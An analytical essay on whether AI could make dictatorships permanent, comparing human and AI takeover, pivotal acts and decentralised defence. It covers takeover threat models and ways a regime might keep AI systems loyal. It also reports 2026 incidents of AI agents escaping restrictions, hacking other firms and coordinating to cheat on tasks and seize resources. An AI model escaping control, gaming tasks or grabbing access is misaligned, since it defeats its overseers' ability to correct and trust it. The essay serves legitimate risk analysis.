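| The ruler dies | China after Mao, 1976 | Keep the ruler alive, or keep pursuing the ruler's goals |
| The elite splits | Soviet leaders choose Gorbachev, 1985 | Identify sceptics near the top, or replace them |
| People revolt | Romania, 1989, when the army changed sides | Detect and disperse opponents without human soldiers |
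| Foreigners defeat the regime | Nazi Germany, 1945 | Give the regime a military lead that rivals can't close |
| The economy falls behind | The Soviet Union in the 1980s | Keep the country productive without free citizens |

Eliminating one of the ways a regime can fall prolongs its rule only slightly if the others remain. For example, a regime with a 1% chance each year of falling in each of these five ways would last about 20 years on average. If AI made revolt impossible, the average would rise to only 25 years. If AI eliminated all but one of the five, it would rise to 100 years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, the regime would need a total risk of about one in 1.4 million per year.

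Real dictators seem to face a similar problem. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) cites Anders Sandberg's estimate that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Stalin and Mao were not average dictators, so Caplan may still be right about the most secure ones.

Unlike life extension, AI could simultaneously block several ways authoritarian rule can end. A government that replaced its soldiers and senior officials with obedient AI would have fewer people who could join a revolt or split the elite.

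### Evidence from existing autocracies

Some evidence already suggests that AI helps autocrats prevent unrest. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied facial recognition in China. They collected 9,267 reports of local protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, and searched almost three million government contracts for facial-recognition AI bought by local security agencies. When unrest in a prefecture was one standard deviation higher, purchases in the next quarter were about 0.20 standard deviations higher.

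Something else, such as a changing local economy, might have affected both unrest and spending, so the researchers also looked at unrest predicted from the weather, which affects whether people protest. This gave a larger effect of 0.35 to 0.38. The result depended somewhat on a random step in the statistical method, and the median over 100 runs was 0.24.

They then tested whether the technology reduced unrest. Weather that usually leads to unrest led to less of it in places where the police had already bought more AI. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect, which makes wealth or better government a less likely explanation. Police forces that bought more AI also hired fewer people afterwards and shifted towards desk jobs. This is a small real example of what Forethought fears, although officers in desk jobs can still refuse orders.

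The study also casts some doubt on Caplan's expectation that repressive regimes will fall behind. Two years after winning their first contract from a security agency in a restive area, AI firms were producing about 49% more software, including products for commercial customers. They also became three times as likely to start exporting.

But Beraja and colleagues warn against crediting AI with most of China's political stability. They studied local unrest, which a regime can survive for decades, rather than disloyalty among its leaders. If Caplan is right, totalitarian regimes were already good at preventing revolt, and facial recognition in the streets would not have stopped the Soviet leadership from choosing Gorbachev.

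The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. About 74% of people live in autocracies, up from 50% in 2005. The report finds 44 countries becoming more autocratic and 18 becoming more democratic, compared with 12 and 27 in 2005. It also no longer classes the United States, where several of the leading AI companies are based, as a liberal democracy.

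These figures suggest that more governments could be tempted to use AI for repression, but they don't show that autocracy has become harder to escape. When an autocracy starts to democratise, it succeeds 70% of the time. According to Re: Russia, V-Dem's founding director, Staffan Lindberg, also thinks the current wave of autocratisation is slower than those of the twentieth century and usually less violent and less consolidated.

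### How a regime could preserve its goals

We can't learn much from existing autocracies about regimes that might last for millions of years, so the case for permanence is mostly theoretical. Holden Karnofsky listed lock-in among the weakest parts of his argument that this century is unusually important. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he called his discussion "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that it relied partly on informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. Riedel, Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman worked out the case for lock-in in much more detail in *AGI and Lock-in*. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, and ask how an institution could use it to keep the same goals.

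The institution would first need to record its goals. A written constitution leaves later readers to guess what its authors would have thought about new problems. With AGI, the founders could instead store a mind that knew their wishes in great detail, such as a simulated human brain or an AI that had questioned them about thousands of difficult cases.

Computers can preserve such a record almost perfectly by keeping several copies. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of an error at a given point, and the errors are independent. A computer that keeps three copies and uses the majority reading will be wrong about 0.03% of the time. With nine copies, the chance of an error is about one in 80 million. Storing the copies far apart would also protect the record from earthquakes and asteroids.

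Keeping AI systems loyal to the recorded goals is harder, because an AI might change its values as it learns. The institution could frequently reset its systems to an earlier, tested state, and have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones. Before a major decision, it could start up many copies of the original mind, tell each the facts in a different order, and check whether they agreed. If a line of philosophical thought kept changing their minds, the institution could ban it. It could even stop technological progress so that new situations rarely arose.

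The institution would also have to control everyone who wasn't loyal. The three researchers estimate that renting roughly the computing power of a human brain cost $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, a full-time AI observer for each of eight billion people would have cost $700 trillion a year, about seven times world output. But the price of computing has fallen at least sixfold per decade, and if that continued for 20 years, the annual cost would be under $20 trillion. Less surveillance would probably be enough, since the institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into space.

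Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that an institution like this could last for at least millions of years. They think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, unless it met aliens. They are more confident that an institution could store its goals than that it could keep AI loyal to those goals. They also point out that people could use the same methods to protect human rights or democracy, which is one reason some longtermists once hoped for a benevolent singleton.

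### The assumption of dominance

*AGI and Lock-in* is about what would be feasible, not what is likely. It describes an institution with no serious military or economic rival, and its claim that this institution could pursue its goals for millions of years assumes that most of the major powers have agreed to create it. A dictator would have to achieve the same dominance without their agreement.

The rest of the argument depends heavily on this assumption. A dominant institution can take its time over alignment because it can stop others from using more capable but less reliable AI. It can also halt progress without falling behind. If a strong rival remained, the regime would have to keep improving its technology, and its AI systems would have to keep learning, which would give their values more chances to change. The dilemma Caplan saw for human officials could then also arise with AI systems.

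### What could still bring it down

Keeping many copies of an AI system and taking a majority vote protects against errors that arise independently. But if all of a regime's AI systems came from the same model, they might share a flaw, and the majority would then approve the mistake. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges a related worry that one successful hack might do far more damage in a centralised world.

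Loyal systems would also carry out a ruler's bad decisions. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and Caplan notes that people under totalitarian rule are afraid to report bad news. AI advisers might be more honest because they have no families to protect, but a ruler who dislikes bad news might train them not to deliver it.

Loyal AI wouldn't automatically settle the succession either. If the systems obeyed whoever held the ruler's office, heirs could still fight over it. If the systems kept pursuing a dead ruler's goals, the heirs would live under a government they couldn't change. To prevent this, they might sabotage the plan while the ruler was alive, and as members of the inner circle they would be well placed to do so. Even simulated copies of the ruler could come into conflict, because each might care about its own happiness.

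The three researchers accept that almost nobody may choose to create an institution they couldn't later change. But a regime wouldn't have to decide everything at the start. It could first make itself secure for a few decades, then use that time to develop more reliable AI and become secure for centuries. It would still have to avoid collapse at every stage. In Ord's terms, a regime that fell after 500 years might count as a terrible dark age rather than an existential catastrophe.

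### A rough estimate

In the 2024 version of 80,000 Hours' profile on stable totalitarianism, Stephen Clare multiplies three guesses about roughly the next century: a 25% chance that technology makes lasting entrenchment possible, a 25% chance that someone then tries it, and a 5% chance that they gain a decisive advantage and succeed. The result is about 0.3%.

The 5% is low partly because Clare expects the rest of the world to resist. Someone who gave an attempt an even chance of success would put the overall risk at about 3%. David Althaus, who co-wrote the earlier paper on malevolent leaders, said he might disagree with Clare about this resistance. He thought a totalitarian regime had a considerably higher chance of controlling a substantial part of humanity's future than Clare did. Althaus quotes the profile's estimate as one in 30,000, and 80,000 Hours said in *Stable totalitarianism*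 that it had revised the article after receiving feedback. 80,000 Hours therefore seems to have raised the estimate about a hundredfold, which suggests that the number is based on very little evidence.

The estimate also leaves out authoritarian regimes that aren't totalitarian. These regimes might last more easily, because a government that keeps its people fairly prosperous has less to fear when they learn about life abroad.

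Clare thinks totalitarianism may be most likely to affect the long-term future by becoming entrenched in one powerful country. Such a regime could oppress a large share of humanity indefinitely without ruling the world. But it would have foreign rivals, so it couldn't stop technological progress without risking defeat.

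## How likely is it, and would it be worse than an AI takeover?

Clare's 0.3% is far lower than the estimate in the most detailed public forecast of extreme power concentration. On 26 November 2026, nonplus put the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%. The forecast appeared in Forethought's newsletter, so it isn't a fully independent check on Forethought's arguments.

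### The 23% forecast

The forecast assumes that superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly everything, arrives this century. It also assumes that people solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Anyone who doubts either assumption would need to scale the 23% down. For example, if superintelligence has an 80% chance of arriving this century and alignment then has a 70% chance of being solved, the overall chance is 0.8 × 0.7 × 23%, or about 13%.

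nonplus gives a separate probability to each route by which a few people might gain control. Most of the risk involves a head of government. On one of the two largest routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. On the other, the elected leader of a democracy teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8%, mostly because the company's own government would probably notice its growing power and could step in.

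The two largest routes have different obstacles. An autocrat has already escaped most checks at home and mainly has to beat other countries. An elected leader may start out leading the most powerful country in the world, but still has to get past its courts, legislature and army.

All these numbers are judgements. nonplus calls them "gut estimates" and combines some of them in a simple model, whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. A model like this can make a forecaster more consistent, but small changes to its inputs can change the result a lot. A route with four steps has a 24% chance overall if each step has a 70% chance, but a 6% chance if each step has a 50% chance. Few people can reliably tell 50% from 70% by intuition for events like these.

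Different assumptions explain some of the gap between 0.3% and 23%. Clare's calculation includes a 25% chance that technology makes lasting entrenchment possible, which the newer forecast largely assumes. Without that factor, Clare's estimate would be about 1.25%. Clare also considered only totalitarian regimes, and 25 people could control the future without running one. The rest probably reflects a real disagreement about how well other people could resist, since Clare gave an attempt only a 5% chance of success.

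### What 2026 adds

Competition between AI companies is the most reassuring evidence. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of each other in capability for a couple of years. The best models that anyone can download are only some months behind. While this lasts, rivals and officials can roughly match any AI that an executive has.

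But Cotra doubts that the race would stay close through an intelligence explosion. If one company pulled far ahead, the police and the army might have to rely on that company's AI to protect them from the same AI. So the close race is good evidence that a company couldn't seize power today, but much weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion, which is the period that worries Cotra.

Poor security has a more mixed effect, making a takeover by a company leader less likely but a victory for an autocracy more likely. Paul Christiano, who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said in November that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they had enough access to extract most of the companies' work on algorithms. If secrets leak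 this easily, an executive will find it hard to keep a lead. But an autocracy with plenty of computing power could steal the same secrets. Christiano fears that if American companies then slowed down for safety, an adversary could race ahead.

Hardware is far more concentrated than software. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia had 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors. This raises the risk somewhat, since anyone who controlled one of these bottlenecks could cut off rivals. But Nvidia and TSMC depend on each other, and a government can pressure both.

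The White House and the AI companies also moved closer together. At a White House lunch on 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a commitment on AI safety. According to *Trump, Big AI go all-in together* (Basu, 2026), it relies on voluntary safeguards, tests run by the companies and third-party reviews, and adds no new federal requirements. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) criticises the commitment for being only "morally binding" and for leaving audits to the companies' own boards, and points out that no public authority receives reports or can punish anyone.

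An alliance between a president and AI companies is part of one of nonplus's two largest routes, so the commitment is evidence of a higher risk, but weak evidence, because nothing in these accounts gives the president control over what the companies' AI systems do. The commitment may matter more for the company routes. The 8% depends on a government that can see when a company is becoming too powerful and is willing to act. A government that leaves testing to the companies will see less, and it will be slower to act against them if, as Basu argues, its fortunes are now closely tied to theirs.

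The alliance could also break. Anthropic and the Department of War have already had a serious dispute, and both partners are unpopular. Basu cites a poll in which 74% of Americans did not trust AI executives, and reports that Trump's approval rating had fallen to record lows. But a government that fell out with the companies might take them over. One commenter on Cotra's article thought partial or full nationalisation was much more likely than a company overpowering the state, and worried that the executive branch would then decide what the most advanced AI systems were trained to do. Like nonplus, this commenter sees heads of government as the greater danger.

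History suggests a lower risk, at least for rich democracies. The political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found in 1997 that no democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. Democracies above that level had survived for a combined 736 years. That record doesn't rule out a risk of 0.4% a year, which would give about a 5% chance of no failures over those 736 years. At that rate, a country would have about a one in three chance of losing its democracy within a century.

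Hungary has since broken the pattern. It was much richer than Argentina had been, and the V-Dem Institute stopped counting it as a democracy under Viktor Orbán. The historical record also comes from countries whose armies and ministries were staffed by people who could refuse orders, so it is good evidence that the risk is low now, but weaker evidence that it will stay low once AI has replaced many of those people. The record has no bearing on whether an autocracy will overtake the democracies.

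This evidence makes a takeover by a company leader look unlikely while the race stays close. It gives much less reason to lower the estimate for heads of government, who account for most of the 23%.

### Would a human ruler be worse than an AI?

Tom Davidson argues that a person who used AI to take over the world might do more harm than an AI that took over for itself. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, an edited version of rough notes that Davidson posted in January 2025, begins by comparing a randomly chosen person with a future AI system. Davidson thinks current models are nicer, more patient, more honest and less selfish than people. Evolution often rewarded humans for selfishness and cruelty, and people still get away with both. But AI developers can mostly choose which behaviour to reward, and can monitor a model's behaviour, and even its reasoning, much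 more closely than anyone can monitor a person's.

Davidson admits that this may not hold for future models. They will probably get most of their training from tasks that a computer can score, such as programming. This could teach them to make steady progress, use resources well and avoid anything the task doesn't require. An AI that cared mainly about these things might fill the future with activity that has little value to people.

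Whoever seizes power is also unlikely to be typical, so AI systems could have better values than people on average and still make worse rulers. Suppose we could score how good someone's values are. In a made-up example, people's scores are spread evenly between 30 and 70, and AI systems' scores between 20 and 100, because we know much less about what values AI systems will have. The average person scores 50 and the average AI 60. But if only those with scores below 40 seize power, the average human ruler scores 35 and the average AI ruler 30.

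Davidson accepts that this is a reason to worry more about AI, but thinks such an example exaggerates the effect. Whether an AI seizes power depends mostly on whether it respects rules and accepts correction, and only partly on how good its goals are. Developers might fail to teach an AI to accept correction but still succeed in giving it fairly good goals.

Selection for bad traits could be stronger among humans, because people who want to rule the world are more likely to be narcissists or psychopaths. Some are also sadistic or vengeful, which Davidson thinks is less likely in an AI. Humans make stupid mistakes more often too, although a ruler could avoid many of them by taking an AI's advice. But dictators often hurt people to gain or keep power, so one who was completely secure and immensely rich would have less reason to. On balance, Davidson leans towards the view that an AI takeover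 would be less bad than a human one.

One of the many people who replied to Davidson's original notes, *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* (2025), thought the claim about goals was wrong because AI systems often learn goals their trainers never intended. For example, a system meant to identify tumours learned to identify the rulers in the pictures. Researchers can usually work out what went wrong in a simple case, but the commenter expected the goals of more complex systems to make less and less sense to people.

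The same commenter argued that an AI takeover is much more likely than a human takeover to cause human extinction, since almost no competent human wants everyone dead. Extinction is permanent, but if some people survive under a terrible ruler, things might improve one day.

A second commenter replied that nobody has ever had enough power to test this, since even Hitler needed millions of Germans. If Hitler could have replaced anyone on Earth with something he preferred, such as an AI, the commenter argued, he might have killed more than 95% of humanity and kept the survivors powerless. The first commenter thought even dictators want love or fear from other people and wouldn't be satisfied with a substitute, while the second expected AI companions to be more interesting than people on almost any measure. The comparison with an AI takeover depends heavily on which of them is right, and there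 is hardly any evidence, because every ruler so far has needed other people for practical reasons.

Another commenter thought that Davidson was probably right if alignment is easy, but that if it is hard, an AI is more likely to take over and likely to have worse values when it does. This commenter expected alignment to get harder as companies relied more on training that rewards models for achieving a result, as OpenAI had done with o1.

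There is some evidence that language models cooperate well, at least in simple games. One commenter cited a study in which GPT-3.5 cooperated about 65% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 37% for humans. In another study, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents learned to cooperate with each other, while GPT-4o agents all ended up refusing to. The commenter warned that the models, unlike the human players, had nothing at stake, so they might look more generous than they otherwise would.

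evhub (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, written by an Anthropic researcher, compares what Claude 3 Opus and a typical human would want after long reflection. The researcher calls the choice between them "a pretty close call" and would probably pick Claude, but is still very worried about future models.

The evidence gives Davidson some support if we compare a random person with a model from 2024 or 2025. It is much less informative about an AI that could take over the world, and if such an AI did take over, its developers must have failed at something important. The possibility of extinction also seems a strong reason to think AI takeover would be worse on average. Human takeover may still have the worst extremes, because a sadist might keep victims alive.

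### How good would the future be otherwise?

We can only measure how bad a takeover would be by comparing it with the future that would have happened instead. Many longtermists had concentrated on avoiding futures with almost no value, such as extinction. In the essay series *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues for also improving the futures in which humanity survives.

Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement to the series, estimates the value of the future by multiplying two numbers. "Surviving" is the probability that we avoid a near-total loss of value this century, and "Flourishing" is how good we should expect the future to be if we do. If Surviving is 90% and Flourishing is 20% of the best that humanity could achieve, the future is worth 18% of the best. Eliminating every existential risk would raise this to 20%, while ensuring that any surviving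 civilisation flourished fully would raise it to 90%.

MacAskill thinks Flourishing could easily be this low. *No easy eutopia*, another essay in the series, calls a future "mostly-great" if it achieves at least half the value of the best feasible future, and considers the view that only a narrow range of futures would qualify. One argument for this view, in *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, is that a future's value may be the product of many factors. With ten factors, achieving 90% on each would give only 35% of the best feasible value, and achieving 100% on nine but 10% on the last would give 10%.

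This changes how bad a fairly benign dictatorship looks. A ruler could keep everyone safe and rich but lose most of the achievable value through one serious moral mistake, for example about how to treat digital minds. But a free society could make the same mistake. Suppose a free society would achieve 20% of the best possible value and the dictatorship would achieve 10%. The dictatorship would then be ten percentage points worse than the free society, and an AI takeover that left nothing of value would be twenty points worse. Both societies would fall short of the best by much more than that, the free society by 80 points and the dictatorship by 90.

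Free societies might do better than this if they keep trying. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, but aircraft are common because people set out to build them. People might aim for a great future in the same way. When power is widely shared, many people can look for mistakes and argue for changing course, while under a single ruler, correcting mistakes depends on whether that ruler wants to hear about them.

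The scale of *Better Futures* can also make a pleasant future sound terrible. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best need not be barren. Our own world without any of its harm and pain might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible. Someone who would be content with such a world could regard a comfortable dictatorship as a much smaller loss than extinction, while on MacAskill's scale the two could be almost equally bad.

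### Would anyone be in control?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject a premise of this comparison, that someone could control a superintelligence built with anything like current methods. They argue that it would kill everyone, including the people who built it, whether a dictator or a democracy built it.

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Yudkowsky and Soares co-wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a shorter version of the argument. It argues that AI won't stop at human ability. In Go, AI went within a year from never beating even the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. In its view, superintelligent systems will very probably pursue goals, current methods will very probably give them the wrong ones, and a system with the wrong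 goals that is much better than humanity at science, business and war will be lethal. MIRI therefore wants governments to intervene aggressively.

Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, add evidence from 2026. AI agents began escaping their restrictions inside OpenAI in May, and by July they were hacking other companies. Large groups of them coordinated to cheat on tasks and get resources and internet access. OpenAI didn't disclose this until the end of July.

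These incidents are good evidence that companies can't yet control their systems reliably, but weaker evidence that nobody ever will be able to, because more careful developers might have more time or better methods. The incidents should still worry a would-be dictator, who would need an AI to stay loyal while it overthrew a government.

Yudkowsky and Soares can accept nonplus's 23% because it assumes that people have solved alignment, which they would say is very unlikely to happen in time. But their argument concerns superintelligence. Even if they are right, someone might take over a country before it is built, using weaker AI that people can still control.

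### Comparing the two dangers

The ranking depends on the probability of each danger multiplied by the share of the future's value it would destroy, compared with a future in which neither happens. This calculation assumes that superintelligence arrives and that AI takes over if alignment fails. If the chance of an AI takeover is q, the chance that a few people gain control is 23% of the remaining probability, or 0.23 × (1 − q).

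Christiano's recent remarks suggest one value for q. Constantin quotes him as saying that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year is "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and that there is "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence in that time unless the industry slows down. If a takeover requires superintelligence, the risk given superintelligence is about 0.10 ÷ 0.33, or 30%. This estimate relies on two rough remarks, and the risk might be lower if superintelligence arrived later and developers had more time to prepare. Other warnings use different time periods. For example, a departing Anthropic safety researcher put the chance that AI could kill everyone within ten years at more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* (2026).

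The shares of value lost in the table are made up.

| Assumptions | Chance: AI takeover | Chance: a few people | Value lost: AI takeover | Value lost: a few people | Expected loss: AI takeover | Expected loss: a few people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30% | 16% | 90% | 50% | 27% | 8% |
| AI takeover is less likely | 10% | 21% | 90% | 50% | 9% | 10% |
| Human rulers are worse than AI | 30% | 16% | 40% | 90% | 12% | 14% |
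| Both dangers are less likely (10% in place of 23%) | 10% | 9% | 90% | 50% | 9% | 4.5% |
| Almost nobody can control superintelligence | 95% | 1% | 100% | 50% | 95% | 0.6% |

AI takeover is the greater danger at the starting point. The easiest way to reverse the ranking is to lower q. To be the greater danger, rule by a few people has to destroy almost twice as much value as an AI takeover if q is 30%, but only about half as much if q is 10%. Agreeing with Davidson can also reverse the ranking, but a slight preference for AI rulers isn't enough when q is 30%.

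Very bad outcomes could matter more than any of this. A future of widespread torture would be worse than no future, so the share of value lost can exceed 100%. Suppose nine in ten human takeovers destroy 40% of the value, and the tenth creates a world as bad as the alternative would have been good, which is a loss of 200%. The average loss is 56%, close to the starting point. If the tenth were ten times as bad, the average loss would be 146%, and human takeover would be worse than extinction on average. Nobody knows how likely such an outcome is, and people who worry most about extreme suffering could reasonably reach a different ranking from everyone else.

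One commenter on Davidson's notes thought the practical question was whether to work on alignment at all, if solving it might just give the world to a dictator. In this calculation, lowering the chance of an AI takeover by ten percentage points raises the chance of rule by a few people by only 2.3 points, because solving alignment usually doesn't lead to a dictatorship. Alignment work would therefore do more harm than good only if rule by a few people were more than four times as bad as rule by AI. Even Davidson's arguments don't support a ratio nearly that high, unless torture is fairly likely. But as alignment work succeeds, a larger share of the remaining danger comes from people.

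## Why did many longtermists turn away from a benevolent single power?

When several groups can build advanced AI, it is harder for any one of them to rule everyone else, but more likely that a careless one will release a system nobody can stop. Some longtermists who feared a careless release more than rule by one group hoped that a single well-governed power would take charge.

### The case for one power

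*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton by its ability to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its territory, such as taxation. A world dictatorship would qualify, but so would a democratic world republic, a friendly superintelligent machine, or a moral code that almost everyone followed and enforced. A singleton could contain people with very different goals, as a liberal democracy does, and might enforce only a few background rules.

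Any singleton could solve problems of global coordination, such as by enforcing a deal between rival countries to end an arms race. Bostrom thought a singleton could also prevent a wasteful race to colonise space, and stop competition from slowly favouring ways of life that nobody would choose. A singleton set up in advance might prevent a state or an individual from using a breakthrough such as superintelligence to harm everyone else. On this view, a single power could protect against the danger that Forethought later described.

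Bostrom also saw the main drawback of a singleton, which is that "all the eggs are in one basket". A badly run country may fall behind its rivals, lose people to emigration or learn from better-run neighbours, but a singleton has no rivals or neighbours. He still thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, so it made sense to ask what a good one would be like.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described how an AI project with a large enough lead could form a singleton. He favoured collaboration between projects, partly because a race would tempt them to neglect safety. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) considered technology more generally, comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Suppose anyone could make a nuclear bomb in their kitchen, and each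 of the world's eight billion people had a one in a billion chance of using one in a given year. There would be about eight explosions a year on average, and about a 0.03% chance of a year without any. Bostrom argued that surviving such a discovery would require extremely effective policing and global governance. As an extreme example, he imagined everyone wearing a device that constantly records sound and video, though he did not recommend it.

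### The argument for a pivotal act

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, from June 2022, contains a similar argument about AI. It has five steps:

1. The ability to build dangerous AI will spread, because suitable chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving. Two years after the leading project could destroy the world, five others could too.
2. If all the powerful actors held back, this would only delay the problem, unless progress in hardware and software stopped completely across the whole world.
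3. Building a weak, safe system doesn't help, because somebody else will build a stronger one.
4. So while only one or a few projects have AGI, one of them must use it to prevent everyone else from building a system that destroys the world. Yudkowsky calls this a "pivotal act".
5. No weak system can perform a pivotal act. Any AI powerful enough to do so is dangerous unless its builders have aligned it.

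Yudkowsky's usual example is an AI that destroys every graphics processor (GPU), the chip developers use to train AI. He says he doesn't advocate this and uses it only to show roughly how powerful the AI would have to be. He was arguing that alignment must work the first time someone uses a dangerous system, not that an AI company should rule the world.

In principle, a group could perform a pivotal act, such as destroying every GPU, and then give up its power. But factories could make new GPUs, so somebody would have to keep preventing people from using them to build dangerous AI. An AI that could destroy every GPU could probably also disable most armies, so everyone else would have to trust whichever group built one first. People who defend pivotal acts often agree that a competent worldwide collaboration would be better, but they don't see one, so they think whoever has the technology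 should act.

The second step looks weaker than the others. Because TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, governments might be able to slow AI down without help from a superhuman system. Yudkowsky could reply that better algorithms will eventually make older chips good enough. The time gained from a slowdown depends on how quickly that happens.

### Critch's objection

Andrew Critch had published a critique of such plans two months earlier, in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). He had heard dozens of people in and around effective altruism argue that the first group to build safe AGI should forcibly shut down all the others. Some were joking, but at least a dozen were serious. The methods he had in mind included hacking competitors, threatening them, and sending tiny robots to destroy their hardware.

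Critch agreed that AGI could cause human extinction and that someone would probably build an unsafe one if the world let every project continue. He objected to the plan partly because it would do harm long before anyone carried it out. A company that planned to attack its competitors would need employees who could tolerate a hostile attitude towards the rest of the world. Other institutions would stop trusting it, and its own staff might begin to suspect new colleagues who expressed doubts. If the company did build powerful AI, its staff would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them. Competitors who learned of the plan from former employees would fear for their own safety and take more risks to get ahead, making the race more dangerous.

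He also thought the conclusion didn't follow, because a company would probably develop other surprising capabilities before AGI. It could demonstrate these to influential outsiders, who could then help regulate AI, so the company wouldn't have to do everything itself at the last minute.

Critch thought humanity should develop ways to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, such as weapons that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, but that AI companies shouldn't plan to build them. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, from June 2022, he proposed that many people and institutions could change humanity's course through many separate acts. He accepted that this would take more coordination, but expected it to involve less extreme risks.

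One commenter on the first essay replied that people favour pivotal acts because they don't expect to persuade institutions like the United Nations, adding that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." Yudkowsky made a related objection to the second essay. According to another commenter's paraphrase, he thought even Critch's own example, an "AI immune system", would require steps well outside what is politically acceptable.

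Critch and the supporters of a pivotal act disagreed largely about whether governments would act in time. The White House safety commitment of September 2026 supports Critch's view a little, because it shows that the heads of the largest AI companies can agree on something with a government. But it gives nobody the power to stop a reckless developer, which supporters of a pivotal act think is necessary.

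Critch's point about distrust applies whatever governments do. It gives even someone who thinks a pivotal act might one day be necessary a reason not to found a company to carry one out.

### Who would be in charge?

People find it harder to hope for a benevolent single power once they have to say who will run it. OpenAI's founders faced this question in 2017. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects their messages, many of which became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman.

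In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". The next month he proposed that a foundation should own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Five people, including Altman and Musk, would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious.

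OpenAI's founders worried about concentrated power from the beginning. In a draft of the launch announcement, Altman wrote that AI should not be "concentrated in the hands of the few". In February 2016 Musk complained that Google's AI lab, DeepMind, had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Greg Brockman, another founder, hoped that many AI agents of similar ability could keep any bad actor in check.

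The founders then discussed turning OpenAI into a company. Musk wanted to control it at first, but expected his control to shrink quickly to a minimum of about 25% as the board grew. On 20 September 2017, Brockman and the founder Ilya Sutskever told him that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They reminded him that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that they all feared Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create one. They therefore thought it was a bad idea to build a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose to. Musk ended the discussions within ten minutes. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* describes this as part of a power struggle that led to Altman becoming chief executive.

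The word "dictatorship" comes from the 2017 quarrel, not from OpenAI's founding. The founders' 2015 messages show that they wanted a rival to Google and disliked the idea of a few people controlling AI, though they also had other motives, including a strong desire to win. Most of the messages came out too late to influence longtermists in 2022, and the founders weren't writing as longtermists. But the quarrel illustrates how hard it is to agree on a trustworthy leader. Less than two years after OpenAI's launch, two of its co-founders didn't trust Musk with the laboratory, which he had helped start because he didn't trust Hassabis.

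By starting another laboratory, they reduced the chance that Google alone would have AGI, but they also added a competitor to the race to build it.

### Defence without a protector

In November 2023, ten days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, published *My techno-optimism*. He took the risk of human extinction from AI seriously, but he saw "far too many plans to save the world" that gave a few people extreme power and relied on them to use it wisely. He cited OpenAI's board as an example, because a handful of people had made a huge decision using secret information and refused to explain it.

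Some of Buterin's reasons were similar to those Forethought later gave, including the worry that robot soldiers would never refuse an order. OpenAI was serving over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and he feared that similar technology would let a political elite of 500 people control a whole country.

He proposed an alternative he called "d/acc", where the "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential, and "acc" for acceleration. He argued that people should speed up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, and choose ones that don't depend on a central authority. His examples include clean indoor air and fast vaccines against pandemics, secure software against hackers, and Community Notes, a system on Twitter that displays corrections when users from across the political spectrum approve of them. He compared these technologies to Switzerland's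 mountains, which helped the country stay free and highly decentralised.

Bostrom's argument for a singleton would be weaker if ordinary buildings filtered out most viruses. A world where people can make weapons in their kitchens seems to need a powerful protector, because a single attacker could kill so many people. With such filters, an engineered pandemic would do less damage, and people would have less reason to accept a protector who might never give up power.

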